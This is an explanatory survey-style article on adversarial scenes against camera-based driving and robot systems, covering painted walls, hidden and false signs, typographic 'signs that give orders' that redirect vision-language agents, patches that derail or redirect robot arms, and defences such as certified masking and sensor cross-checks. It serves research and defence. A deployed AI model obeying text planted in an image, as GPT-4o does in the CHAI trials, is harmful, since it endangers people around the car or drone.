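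Because of sign memory, the sceptics have a better argument than they had in 2017, at least about hidden signs. If the car can store a sign after one good view, an attack that hides the sign in most frames can still fail on most approaches to it. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing hiding attacks are unlikely to affect commercial systems in general.

Sceptics can also point out that stealing a stop sign is an easier way to make cars miss it, and that this works on human drivers too. People can still read an altered sign, so it is less likely to attract attention, but it also does less harm as long as an attentive person is driving. In the rooftop tests, a successful attack meant that an icon was missing from the dashboard, and the researchers did not test whether a car would then drive through a junction.

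The 6.67% figure may understate the risk. It is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen published patch works on a randomly chosen car function, but an attacker doesn't have to choose at random. Someone who owned a C2 could try six patches on a quiet road and keep the two that worked. Morgulis and colleagues used this kind of selection to get from a pessimistic 5% to 40%, and they did the selection without using the car. A patch that works on one C2 will probably work on others with the same software, and a patch on a public sign is exposed to every car that passes.

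Paul was expecting the wall when he braked, but other drivers may be less alert. AMCI Testing warns that a system that nearly always drives well will lull people into supervising it less closely.

False signs and false obstacles seem to merit more concern than hidden signs, because memory helps the adversary and because unnecessary braking can cause a crash even if the driver is alert. The evidence on them is much more limited, and comes mainly from individual demonstrations, such as Nassi's projected pedestrian and the checkerboard that the University of Florida team projected onto a vehicle. Nobody seems to have tested false signs on several production cars the way Wang and colleagues tested hidden ones.

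Reporters who covered the painted walls were mostly more concerned about ordinary hazards. Dnistran calls the wall scenario extremely unlikely, and Tangermann regrets that Paul didn't repeat Rober's runs in simulated rain and fog, which matter more to most drivers. They are surely right that ordinary hazards are more common. No crash on a public road appears to have been traced to an adversarial sign or a painted wall, while the regulator has nine crashes in glare, dust and similar conditions. But frequency is a weaker guide to deliberate attacks than to weather, because an attacker can choose the place, the moment and the model of car.

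## Do models that read and reason about a scene fail less?

A driver who sees a street painted on a wall can use background knowledge, such as that murals exist and that real streets don't have a kerb running across them. A sign detector can't do this, because it only locates objects and picks a label for each one from a fixed list. A vision-language model (VLM) has learned from text as well as pictures, including descriptions of murals, film sets and practical jokes, so it might recognise that a scene is staged.

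### What a language model adds

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, a study of misleading signs, describe a VLM as

$$y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))$$

The vision encoder $f_v$ turns the image $I$ into lists of numbers, and the tokenizer $f_t$ does the same for the user's text prompt $p$. Both sets of lists have the same format, so the language model $f_l$ can process them together and produce the text answer $y$.

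Most of the general knowledge is in $f_l$, which can connect clues that a detector would treat separately, such as a stop sign and the advertisement around it. Yao and colleagues used this kind of knowledge when they had a VLM help decide where glass or mirrors made stereo depth unreliable.

But $f_l$ gets information about the image only from the output of $f_v$. If the encoder has lost the faint edge that distinguishes a mural from a real scene, knowledge about murals won't recover it. The shared format also creates a weakness that a detector doesn't have. Text in the image reaches $f_l$ alongside the prompt, and nothing in the formula marks the prompt as instructions and the text in the image as part of the scene.

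### How well do current models see?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%.

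Much of that drop would occur even if the model's errors were independent. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right $0.97^4$, or 89%, of the time. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence of systematic failure, but it matters more for a robot, which has to be right many times in a row.

The kind of error is more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. That is what we would expect if the encoder had already lost the detail. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test from October 2026, points the same way. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures of 24 models by cause and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. (Most of the rest were wrong inferences about things the picture implies but doesn't show.)

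*HumanSightBench* (2026) provides better evidence of systematic failure. It tested eight models three times each on 2,876 perception problems, and all eight failed all three times on 16% of them. That figure predates the results for GPT-6 Astra. The models did worst at counting. The best score for recognising text was only 45.3%, so even the newest models can misread a sign.

Depth also remains a weak point. *TuringSpace* (2026) had models solve interactive puzzles that show a 3D scene on a flat screen. Misjudged depth was the most common cause of failure for every model, accounting for 34% to 46% of its failures. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Seeing the result of an action often didn't help, because the models misread that picture as well.

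However, these models can judge some spatial relations well. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations such as which object is closer, while people answered 87.2%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models saw different subsets of the questions.

None of these tests uses a real scene built to deceive a camera, and none compares a VLM with a detector on the same scene. They still suggest that longer reasoning will help little when a scene exploits the vision encoder.

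### Illusions where there are none

Knowing about visual tricks can also cause errors. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) includes a version of the Müller-Lyer arrowhead illusion in which one line really is much longer than the other. People see this immediately, but several leading models answered as if it were the original illusion, in which the lines are equal.

Ullman made such a counterpart for each of ten illusions. The counterpart to the ambiguous duck-rabbit drawing was an ordinary duck, and the counterpart to a grid in which people see imaginary grey blobs was a grid with real ones. Most illusions also had a simpler control image to check that the model could answer the basic question. A model scored a point on an illusion if it reported what people seem to see or said that the picture was an illusion. On the counterparts and controls, it had to report what was there.

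GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the illusions, but they also reported most of the counterparts as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the prompt called the picture a visual illusion. They even reported some of the plain controls as illusions. Five smaller models didn't show this pattern, but their answers were poor throughout.

Ullman thinks the models more likely matched each picture to similar ones in their training data than perceived the illusions as people do. A model that works this way would be unreliable on staged scenes, because it might correctly label a painted tunnel as a trick but might also give a real tunnel that label.

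Those results date from December 2024. In March 2026, Wang and Wang found in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* that VLMs still overwhelmingly reported an illusion, even in pictures altered to remove it. They suspect the training data contain too many genuine illusions. They also saw a model mark up a picture with pixel accuracy and then draw the wrong conclusion from its marks.

By November the picture was better, at least for the two models in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026). The test included control images in which the two sides really differed by 10%. This is how often Haiku and Sonnet, two of Anthropic's models, chose the side that was physically larger:

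| Model | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 77% | 100% |
| Sonnet | 99% | 100% |

On the genuine illusions, the models gave the illusory answer in at most 13% of calls when asked for the physical fact. They gave it in 71% to 89% of calls when asked how the figure looked, even if the prompt stated the true answer. The illusory answer is arguably correct for the question about appearance, since knowing the truth doesn't change how the lines look to a person.

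So the failure Ullman described has become rare in some current models, and longer reasoning did help here. But the tests didn't use Ullman's images, and both models come from the same company.

### Signs that give orders

In a typographic attack, someone uses words in a picture to change a model's answer, for example by putting a false label on a piece of fruit. Burbano and colleagues describe how the method developed. One team placed words at random in images. Another had a VLM write misleading text with a supporting sentence, and put it in blank space at the edge of the picture. SceneTAP, from 2025, had a VLM choose both the text and a plausible place for it in the scene.

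These methods mostly changed a model's answers about a picture, and each attack was made for one picture. CHAI is instead meant to change what a machine does. The attacker can query the model and knows its standing instructions, but has no access to its internals. A search program varies a sign's wording and appearance and keeps the combinations that change the model's decision across a set of images.

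Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 on three tasks. A driving agent chose a manoeuvre from six camera images, a drone chose a roof to land on, and a tracking drone decided which car matched a description. Both models were already dated when the paper appeared and are far behind those of late 2026.

The paper's headline success rates are 81.8% for driving, 72.8% for drone landing and 95.5% for object tracking. In all of these trials, software had added the sign to an existing or simulated image. The next table shows how often the models gave the attacker's intended answer on images that the search had not used:

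| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Object tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The smaller model often gave the dangerous answer even when there was no sign, so the sign accounts for only about 18 of the 51 percentage points in driving. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but followed the sign more often when there was one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading. If they are right, better reading will make this weakness worse unless models also learn which signs to ignore. We can't tell from CHAI whether newer models have learned that.

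The meaning of the words mattered more than the look of the sign. With optimised colours but poorly chosen words, GPT-4o gave the intended answer in 6.3% of landing trials and never in tracking. Once the words were right, optimising the sign's appearance raised the rate for landing from 25.5% to 72.8%. A sign tuned to a single image worked 84.4% of the time on that image but 48.4% on new ones, so text can overfit to one view much as a printed pattern does.

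In a flight simulator, the drone always landed on the clear roof when neither roof had a sign. When there was a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris, the drone landed on that roof in 92% of runs.

In the more modest physical trials, the researchers parked one small robot car in front of another, so that the correct decision was to stop, and photographed the scene from the rear car with and without a printed sign. GPT-4o told the car to go ahead in 4.3% of the photographs without a sign and in 87.8% or 92.5% of those with one, depending on where the sign was. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% or 42.1%. These percentages are not collision rates. The physical trials also lacked a control with irrelevant text on the sign, though the digital trials with poorly chosen words partly make up for this.

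In one explanation, GPT-4o identified the car in front, noted that moving forward could cause a crash, read the sign, and concluded that going ahead was safe. It had detected everything it needed, so better perception wouldn't have prevented this error, though a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its answer. Ignoring all text wouldn't work either, because a car has to obey some signs, including those that road workers hold up.

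### Patches beside a robot arm

A vision-language-action model (VLA) answers with movements instead of words. At each step $t$, it takes a camera image $x_t$ and the user's instruction $l$ and outputs an action $a_t$, which changes what the camera sees next:

$$a_t = f(x_t, l), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the physics that determines the next state. This loop gives the robot chances to correct a bad movement, but a printed patch stays in view and can spoil the corrections too.

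In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) designed a patch from only the opening frames of a task and then left it unchanged. Their optimiser shifts the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and pushes the robot arm towards sharply curved paths. The optimiser needs some access to the model's internals.

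They tested a printed patch on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. To see how much of this could be chance, we can calculate the range of true rates that fit a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ trials. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

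with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For the first task, it gives 58% to 83% without the patch and 6% to 24% with it. These ranges are far apart, and so are those for the second task, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The experiment had no control print, however, and any large printed sheet in the camera's view might have caused some of the failures.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, did use such a control, though in simulation. In this work from November 2026, they computed a patch with full access to one robot model, FastWAM, and then tried it unchanged on four others. The first three models in the table are world action models, which also predict how the scene will change. Each figure is the share of 400 trials in which the robot completed its task:

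| Robot model | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The random pattern alone caused about half of FastWAM's losses. For the other four models it caused between a tenth and a quarter, so most of their damage came from the patch's design. The patch transferred strongly across models that generate movements in quite different ways.

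The patch's position also mattered. When the same patch was on parts of the table irrelevant to the task, success rates were 50% to 91%. When the researchers moved it from the first of two objects to the second, the robot still handled the first object correctly in 90% of the failed runs, so the patch disrupted one step rather than the robot's vision in general. Printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the main text gives no success rates for those trials.

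All these patches look like coloured noise, which someone would probably notice on a workbench. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used an image generator to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures. They needed only the robot's chosen actions, not its internals, but the default search took about 200,000 queries per patch. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary picture in view, and 79% to 86% with a patch made this way. (The paper labels the 79% "physical" because of the data behind the patch, but the robot was still a simulated one.)

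A real arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when someone removed it, and froze again when it came back. This sequence makes a coincidence unlikely, but it was a demonstration on one task, without a measured success rate.

### Making a robot do something else

Making a robot complete a different task is harder than making it fail. Older methods compute a patch from a recording of the robot doing the attacker's intended task. But the patch changes how the robot moves, so the robot soon reaches positions that aren't in the recording.

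Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, deal with this by repeating three steps. They run the robot with the current patch and record the positions it reaches. At those positions, they record the actions the same model outputs when its instruction is the attacker's task. Then they adjust the patch so that the model outputs those actions under the user's real instruction. The method needs full access to the model.

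In the physical test, the user's instruction was to pick up a toy bee, and the patch was meant to make the arm pick up a watch. It did so in 8 of 15 trials with the new method and in 4 of 15 with an older one. For the new method, the Wilson formula gives

$$\frac{0.533 + 0.128 \pm 0.283}{1.256}$$

or about 30% to 75%. For the older method it gives 11% to 52%. The ranges overlap widely. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates are the same, but a direct calculation agrees with it here. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of at least four successes would still occur in about a quarter of such experiments.

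The test is much better evidence that a patch can redirect the arm at all. Without a patch, the arm picked up the bee in all 15 trials, so the eight times it went to the watch with a patch present are unlikely to be due to chance. In simulations, the new patches also did better on average across five models, by 53.5% to 46.6%, although the older method did better on one.

Redirection seems to transfer poorly. When Ye and colleagues tried patches designed for one model, InstructVLA, on a variant of it, at most 12% of the attempts succeeded. Disrupting a robot probably transfers better because a robot can fail at a task in many more ways than it can complete a particular one.

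InstructVLA is also the closest test here of whether reasoning protects a robot, because it writes out its reasoning before it acts. In simulation, patches that targeted only its actions redirected it in 8.8% of runs, and patches that targeted only its reasoning did so in 11.2%. TRAP, an earlier method that targets both, succeeded in 64.0%. Such a model may therefore be hard to redirect through its actions alone, but a patch can also manipulate its reasoning. Rewording the user's instruction without changing its meaning reduced TRAP's success rate to 24.4%. The patch depended on the exact wording of the instruction, which an attacker who can only put up a printed picture doesn't control.

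## Which defences work, and against which scenes?

Many defences counter one trick. GhostBuster looks for horizontal stripes, for example, and the repairs for painted depth and for repeated patterns each correct one kind of error. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, note that no single mechanism covers every threat to image classifiers. More general defences also assume something about the scene, and each fails when its assumption does:

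| Defence | Assumption about the scene | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | It resembles the attacks used in training | Usually light, geometry and text |
| Patch detection and removal | The pattern looks out of place | Light, geometry and text |
| Certified masking | The change fits inside a small part of the image | Most light and geometry, and large written signs |
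| Cross-checking sensors | It misleads one sensor but not the others | Text, and prints or light that change only what a sign seems to say |
| Active viewing | It works only from some positions | Text, and anything that works from all sides |

A fair test of a defence needs an adversary who knows how the defence works and designs the scene to defeat both the defence and the model. Otherwise, the test shows only that old attacks no longer work.

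### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. For patches, it amounts to

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p} \; L\big(f_\theta(A(x,p)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into picture $x$, $f_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $L$ measures the error on the correct label $y$. An inner search looks for the patch that does the most damage, and training then adjusts the model to resist it. The search has to run again as the model changes, so it usually takes only a few steps each time.

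The method tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks rely on useful but fragile features, a model that learns to ignore those features loses some real information.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of accuracy while comparing several defences in simulation. On face recognition, adversarial training lowered accuracy without an attack from 88.9% to 79.6%. It gave very little protection in return, since the most damaging informed attack still let one person pass as another in 96.6% of cases, compared with 100% for the undefended model. Adversarial training worked much better on 3D objects, where it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and reduced the success rate of an informed attack from 100% to 59.8%.

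The poor result on faces may reflect a mismatch between the training, which used rectangular patches, and the attacks, at least some of which took the shape of glasses. The researchers were also promoting a rival defence, so they had less reason to tune this one well. But defenders should expect such mismatches, since nobody can train on every pattern that a stranger might print. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on patches to resist a projected stripe or a mural.

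### Finding and removing the patch

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and cleans the image first. A second network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, and the software blanks them out. This works if the patch looks different from everything else in the scene.

Yang and colleagues tested two such methods, Segment and Complete and PatchZero, on vehicles in a driving simulator. Both had trained on patches made with expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacks tried to hide the vehicle from a detector, using either a noise-like pattern or a mosaic camouflage that blends into the surroundings. The table shows average precision, so higher numbers mean a better defence:

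| Defence | No patch | Noise-like pattern | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Segment and Complete | 79.3% | 31.7% | 39.1% |
| PatchZero | 80.9% | 76.1% | 40.5% |

PatchZero undid most of the damage from the noise-like pattern but almost none from the camouflage. Segment and Complete failed on both, partly because it covered too much of the picture.

Even noise-like patches are hard to detect if the detector wasn't trained on them. For *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted ten different patches into ordinary photographs and trained classifiers to tell patched images from clean ones. When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best classifier was about 99% accurate. When they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on one collection of photographs and 76.9% on another. Guessing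 would be 50% accurate if the test sets were balanced.

Simulated camera noise, of three kinds, lowered these last figures by another 5 to 6 points. It also appeared to worsen the patches' effect on image classifiers. ResNet-50 correctly classified 60.9% of patched images, but only 12% to 20% of images with both a patch and noise. The study has no figures for noise alone, so it can't show how much of that drop is due to the patch.

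An accuracy of 77% would be of little use on a road, where nearly every frame is clean. A detector that wrongly flagged even 10% of clean frames would raise three false alarms a second on a camera that records 30 frames a second.

Kumar and Agarwal used only edited images and report no test against an adversary who knows about the defence. This matters because the detector is usually a neural network too, so an optimiser can search for a pattern that fools both it and the main model. If a cleaning step provides no gradient, the adversary can substitute a smooth imitation, much as Phan and colleagues did with camera chips. In the face tests by Yang and colleagues, white-box attacks that did not account for PatchZero succeeded in 3% to 27% of impersonation attempts, while the most successful attack that did account for it succeeded in 99%.

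### A guarantee from masks

A certified defence relies on a proof that attacks within set limits will fail, rather than on a detector that an attacker might evade. In the usual version, the attacker may put any pattern into one square of the image and may know everything about the model and the defence. The defender assumes only a maximum size for the square.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, prove such a guarantee by covering parts of the image with blank masks. At least one mask has to hide the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, a mask width of

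$$m = p + s - 1$$

is enough. Take a 5-pixel patch and masks that start every 5 pixels. The last mask to start at or before the patch's left edge starts at most 4 pixels before it, so the patch ends within 9 pixels of that mask's start. A 9-pixel mask therefore hides it. The same argument applies vertically, and a 6 × 6 grid of these masks covers a 32 × 32 image.

PatchCleanser then chooses a label as follows:

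1. It applies each mask separately and classifies every masked image. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label, keeps that mask in place, and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the resulting labels match the minority label, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

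The guarantee applies to a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ if the classifier $f$ gets the unaltered picture right under every pair of masks:

$$f(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

The symbol $\odot$ means the mask blanks out part of the picture. A pair can use the same mask twice, so 36 masks give 666 combinations to check.

Suppose someone adds a patch. One mask hides it completely and leaves the same image as if the patch had never been there, so that mask gives the correct label. The labels in step 1 therefore can't all agree on a wrong answer. A wrong minority label can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label, breaking the agreement. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes because its first mask has already hidden the patch and every second mask leaves a clean image. The majority label is therefore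 chosen in step 3 only if it is correct.

This argument applies whatever the patch looks like. A camouflaged patch is no more effective against the defence than a patch of noise, and a small misleading label also counts as a patch.

### How much the guarantee covers

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet the condition and so stay correct under any permitted patch. The table adds results from three newer papers: *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser; *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025); and *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

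| Method and images | Patch, as a share of the image | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| PatchCURE, ImageNet | 0.5% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| CertMask, ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCleanser, traffic signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| The same, with mask-aware training | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

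CertMask has the highest figure on ImageNet, but its guarantee looks weaker than its name suggests, so PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer number. CertMask uses a single round of masks, placed so that exactly six cover the patch wherever it is. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly six times, it returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. Suppose there are 36 masks. The six that cover the patch give the correct label, and part of the patch remains visible with the other 30. If one of those 30 also gives the correct label and 29 share a wrong one, the correct label appears seven times, so CertMask returns the majority label, which is wrong. A real patch might not cause this, but a proof has to rule it out, and the paper's theorems show only that enough masks cover the patch.

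Traffic signs are difficult because a mask that hides a patch in the middle of a sign also hides the digits, and without them limits of 30, 50 and 80 look alike. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on signs covered by random pairs of masks, choosing masks near the centre more often. This mask-aware training, shown in the last row, raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%, and the proof still holds.

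They also tried actual patches, all of them digital and computed against the classifier without its masks. The original PatchCleanser classified 74.6% of the patched signs correctly, slightly fewer than with no defence (76.6%), because the ordinary classifier handled masked signs badly. Mask-aware training raised this to 85.7%. The proof covers attackers who know about the defence, but these patches were designed without taking it into account.

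The size limit is strict for a road sign. If a 75 cm sign filled the image, a square sticker covering 2.4% of the area would be about 12 cm across. Eykholt and colleagues used stickers in several pieces, which the one-patch version doesn't cover. Masks can handle two patches in principle, but Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE certified no images against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels, each about 4.6% of the picture.

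The camera can also break the assumption. Sharpening and compression spread a patch's influence a few pixels beyond its edge, which a larger mask could cover. But a bright patch that changes the automatic exposure alters the whole frame, so masking can't remove its effect. Murals, distorted rooms and projected stripes that cross a whole sign are outside the guarantee for the same reason.

Certified accuracy also gives no guarantee about the picture a car has just taken. PatchCleanser's condition must be checked on the clean image, which the car doesn't have. Zhou and colleagues' method, MRCert, can certify some pictures that already contain a patch by using up to four masks at once. It certified 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures that a 16-pixel patch had caused the base model to misclassify, while PatchCURE certified none. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one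 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

### Cross-checking with other sensors

Masking can't expose a mural, but a sensor that measures distance directly can. Lidar times a laser pulse on its way to a surface and back, so the distance is

$$Z = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the travel time. A wall 10 metres away returns the pulse after about 67 billionths of a second, whatever is painted on it. A real car at 40 metres would take four times as long. Paint can change how much of the pulse comes back but not, in any useful way, when it does. That probably explains why the Lexus with lidar stopped at Mark Rober's painted wall.

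Radar also measures distance, but it might have done worse on that wall because plastic foam is mostly air and reflects radio waves weakly. A second sensor helps only if it can detect the material in front of it.

The car then needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. Suppose a mural hides a wall from the camera in 90% of approaches, and the lidar independently misses the wall in 1%. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses the wall only when both fail, which happens in 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of approaches. If it brakes only when both report one, it misses the wall in 90.1%. Braking on either report looks clearly better here, but it also lets a projected pedestrian stop the car by fooling the camera alone.

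The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but an object's shape affects both camera and lidar. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, published by Yulong Cao and colleagues in 2021, showed that an optimiser could shape a 3D-printed object so that driving software combining the two sensors failed to detect it. The light-bending film from the Technical University of Munich could also mislead both sensors if it shifted their views by the same angle, because their readings would agree but be wrong.

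Extra distance sensors also don't help much in working out what an object means. A lidar can confirm that there is a flat octagon ahead, but not whether the camera has misread the word on it. A second camera could reveal the error if the scene exploits a quirk of the first camera's shutter or lens, but a sticker will appear in both cameras' images.

A robot can also check its camera images against the sensors in its arm's joints, which measure where the arm is and can't be changed by a printed patch. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) starts from the observation that patches which work across many tasks tend to disturb how the model represents the arm. Some create features that resemble a second arm, and others suppress the features of the real one.

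Their program uses the joint readings, the arm's known dimensions and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear. It then scores how closely each small region of the image, as the model encodes it, resembles an arm. The mismatch is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k \, d_k^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is region $k$'s share of the total resemblance and $d_k$ its distance from the nearest place where the arm should be. If all the resemblance is where it should be, $D$ is zero. If a patch 50 pixels away attracts a tenth of it, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 2500}$, or about 16 pixels. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the program blocks the regions that contribute most until the mismatch is small enough or it reaches a limit.

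In simulation, the defence made robots under attack much more likely to complete their tasks, and Wang and colleagues report that it also worked on a real arm. They also tried two informed attacks, one that preserved the arm's features and one that kept $D$ low, but both constraints made the patch less harmful. A patch that confused the model only about which object to pick up might still evade the defence, since the arm would look normal.

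### Moving to get a second view

The Ames room illusion works from the peephole, but a step to one side reveals the slanted walls. Many printed adversarial patterns also fail when the camera moves. Active viewing takes advantage of this by letting the system choose where to look next. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) introduced a version with two linked networks. One combines each new image with information from earlier ones, and the other uses the result to choose the next movement.

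Yang and colleagues extended the method to plan several steps ahead. Their program learns by trial and error, with a reward for every step of

$$r_t = L(\hat{y}_{t-1}, y) - \gamma L(\hat{y}_t, y)$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the system's answer after step $t$, $L$ is its error, and $\gamma$ is a factor that gives later rewards less weight. The system receives a reward for a movement if the next view makes its answer more accurate.

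They tested it on 3D faces reconstructed from photographs, with a simulated camera that could turn only within limits, so that it couldn't win by hiding the patch from view. The table shows how often a patch let one person pass as another. An ordinary optimiser made one kind of patch, and the other kind averaged over viewpoints up to 15 degrees to either side:

| System | Ordinary patch | Patch averaged over viewpoints |
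|---|---|---|
| Fixed view | 100% | 89% |
| Random movement | 4.2% | 76.8% |
| Views combined over time | 18.1% | 30.8% |
| Learned movement added | 3.1% | 11.3% |
| Planning several steps ahead, full version | 2.1% | 7.4% |

(Another table in the paper lists the 89% figure as 98%.) Random movement was enough to defeat the ordinary patches, which makes sense if they depended on one view. It did little against patches built for a moving camera. Against those patches, most of the gain came from combining the views and choosing them well.

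The researchers also let informed adversaries compute gradients through the whole process or attack its two networks separately. The strongest of these attacks succeeded in 7.4% of impersonation attempts and 14.4% of attempts to avoid recognition. On 3D objects, an informed attack succeeded 29.0% of the time, compared with at least 45% for every other defence they tried. In the driving simulator, the system's average precision stayed at about 83% against both the noise-like pattern and the camouflage that PatchZero could not remove. All these tests took place in simulation.

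An adversary who expects the camera to move can also stop using flat patches. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) argues that such patches lose much of their effect on robots with a camera on the wrist, because the view changes whenever the arm moves. It instead designs solid objects that mislead the robot from many viewpoints. Athalye and colleagues had already shown in 2017, with a 3D-printed turtle, that a solid object can mislead an image classifier in this way. A written sign can work from many viewpoints without an optimiser, because text usually stays legible from different angles.

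A car's camera also can't change its viewpoint as freely as a camera in a simulator. Driving provides new views, and sign memory already makes some use of them, but nearly all the movement is forwards. For a sign 3 metres to the side of the car's path, the viewing angle is about 4 degrees at 40 metres and 9 degrees at 20 metres. That change is well within the 15 degrees that the stronger face patches allowed for. The angle reaches 17 degrees at 10 metres, when a car at 50 km/h is less than a second from passing the sign.
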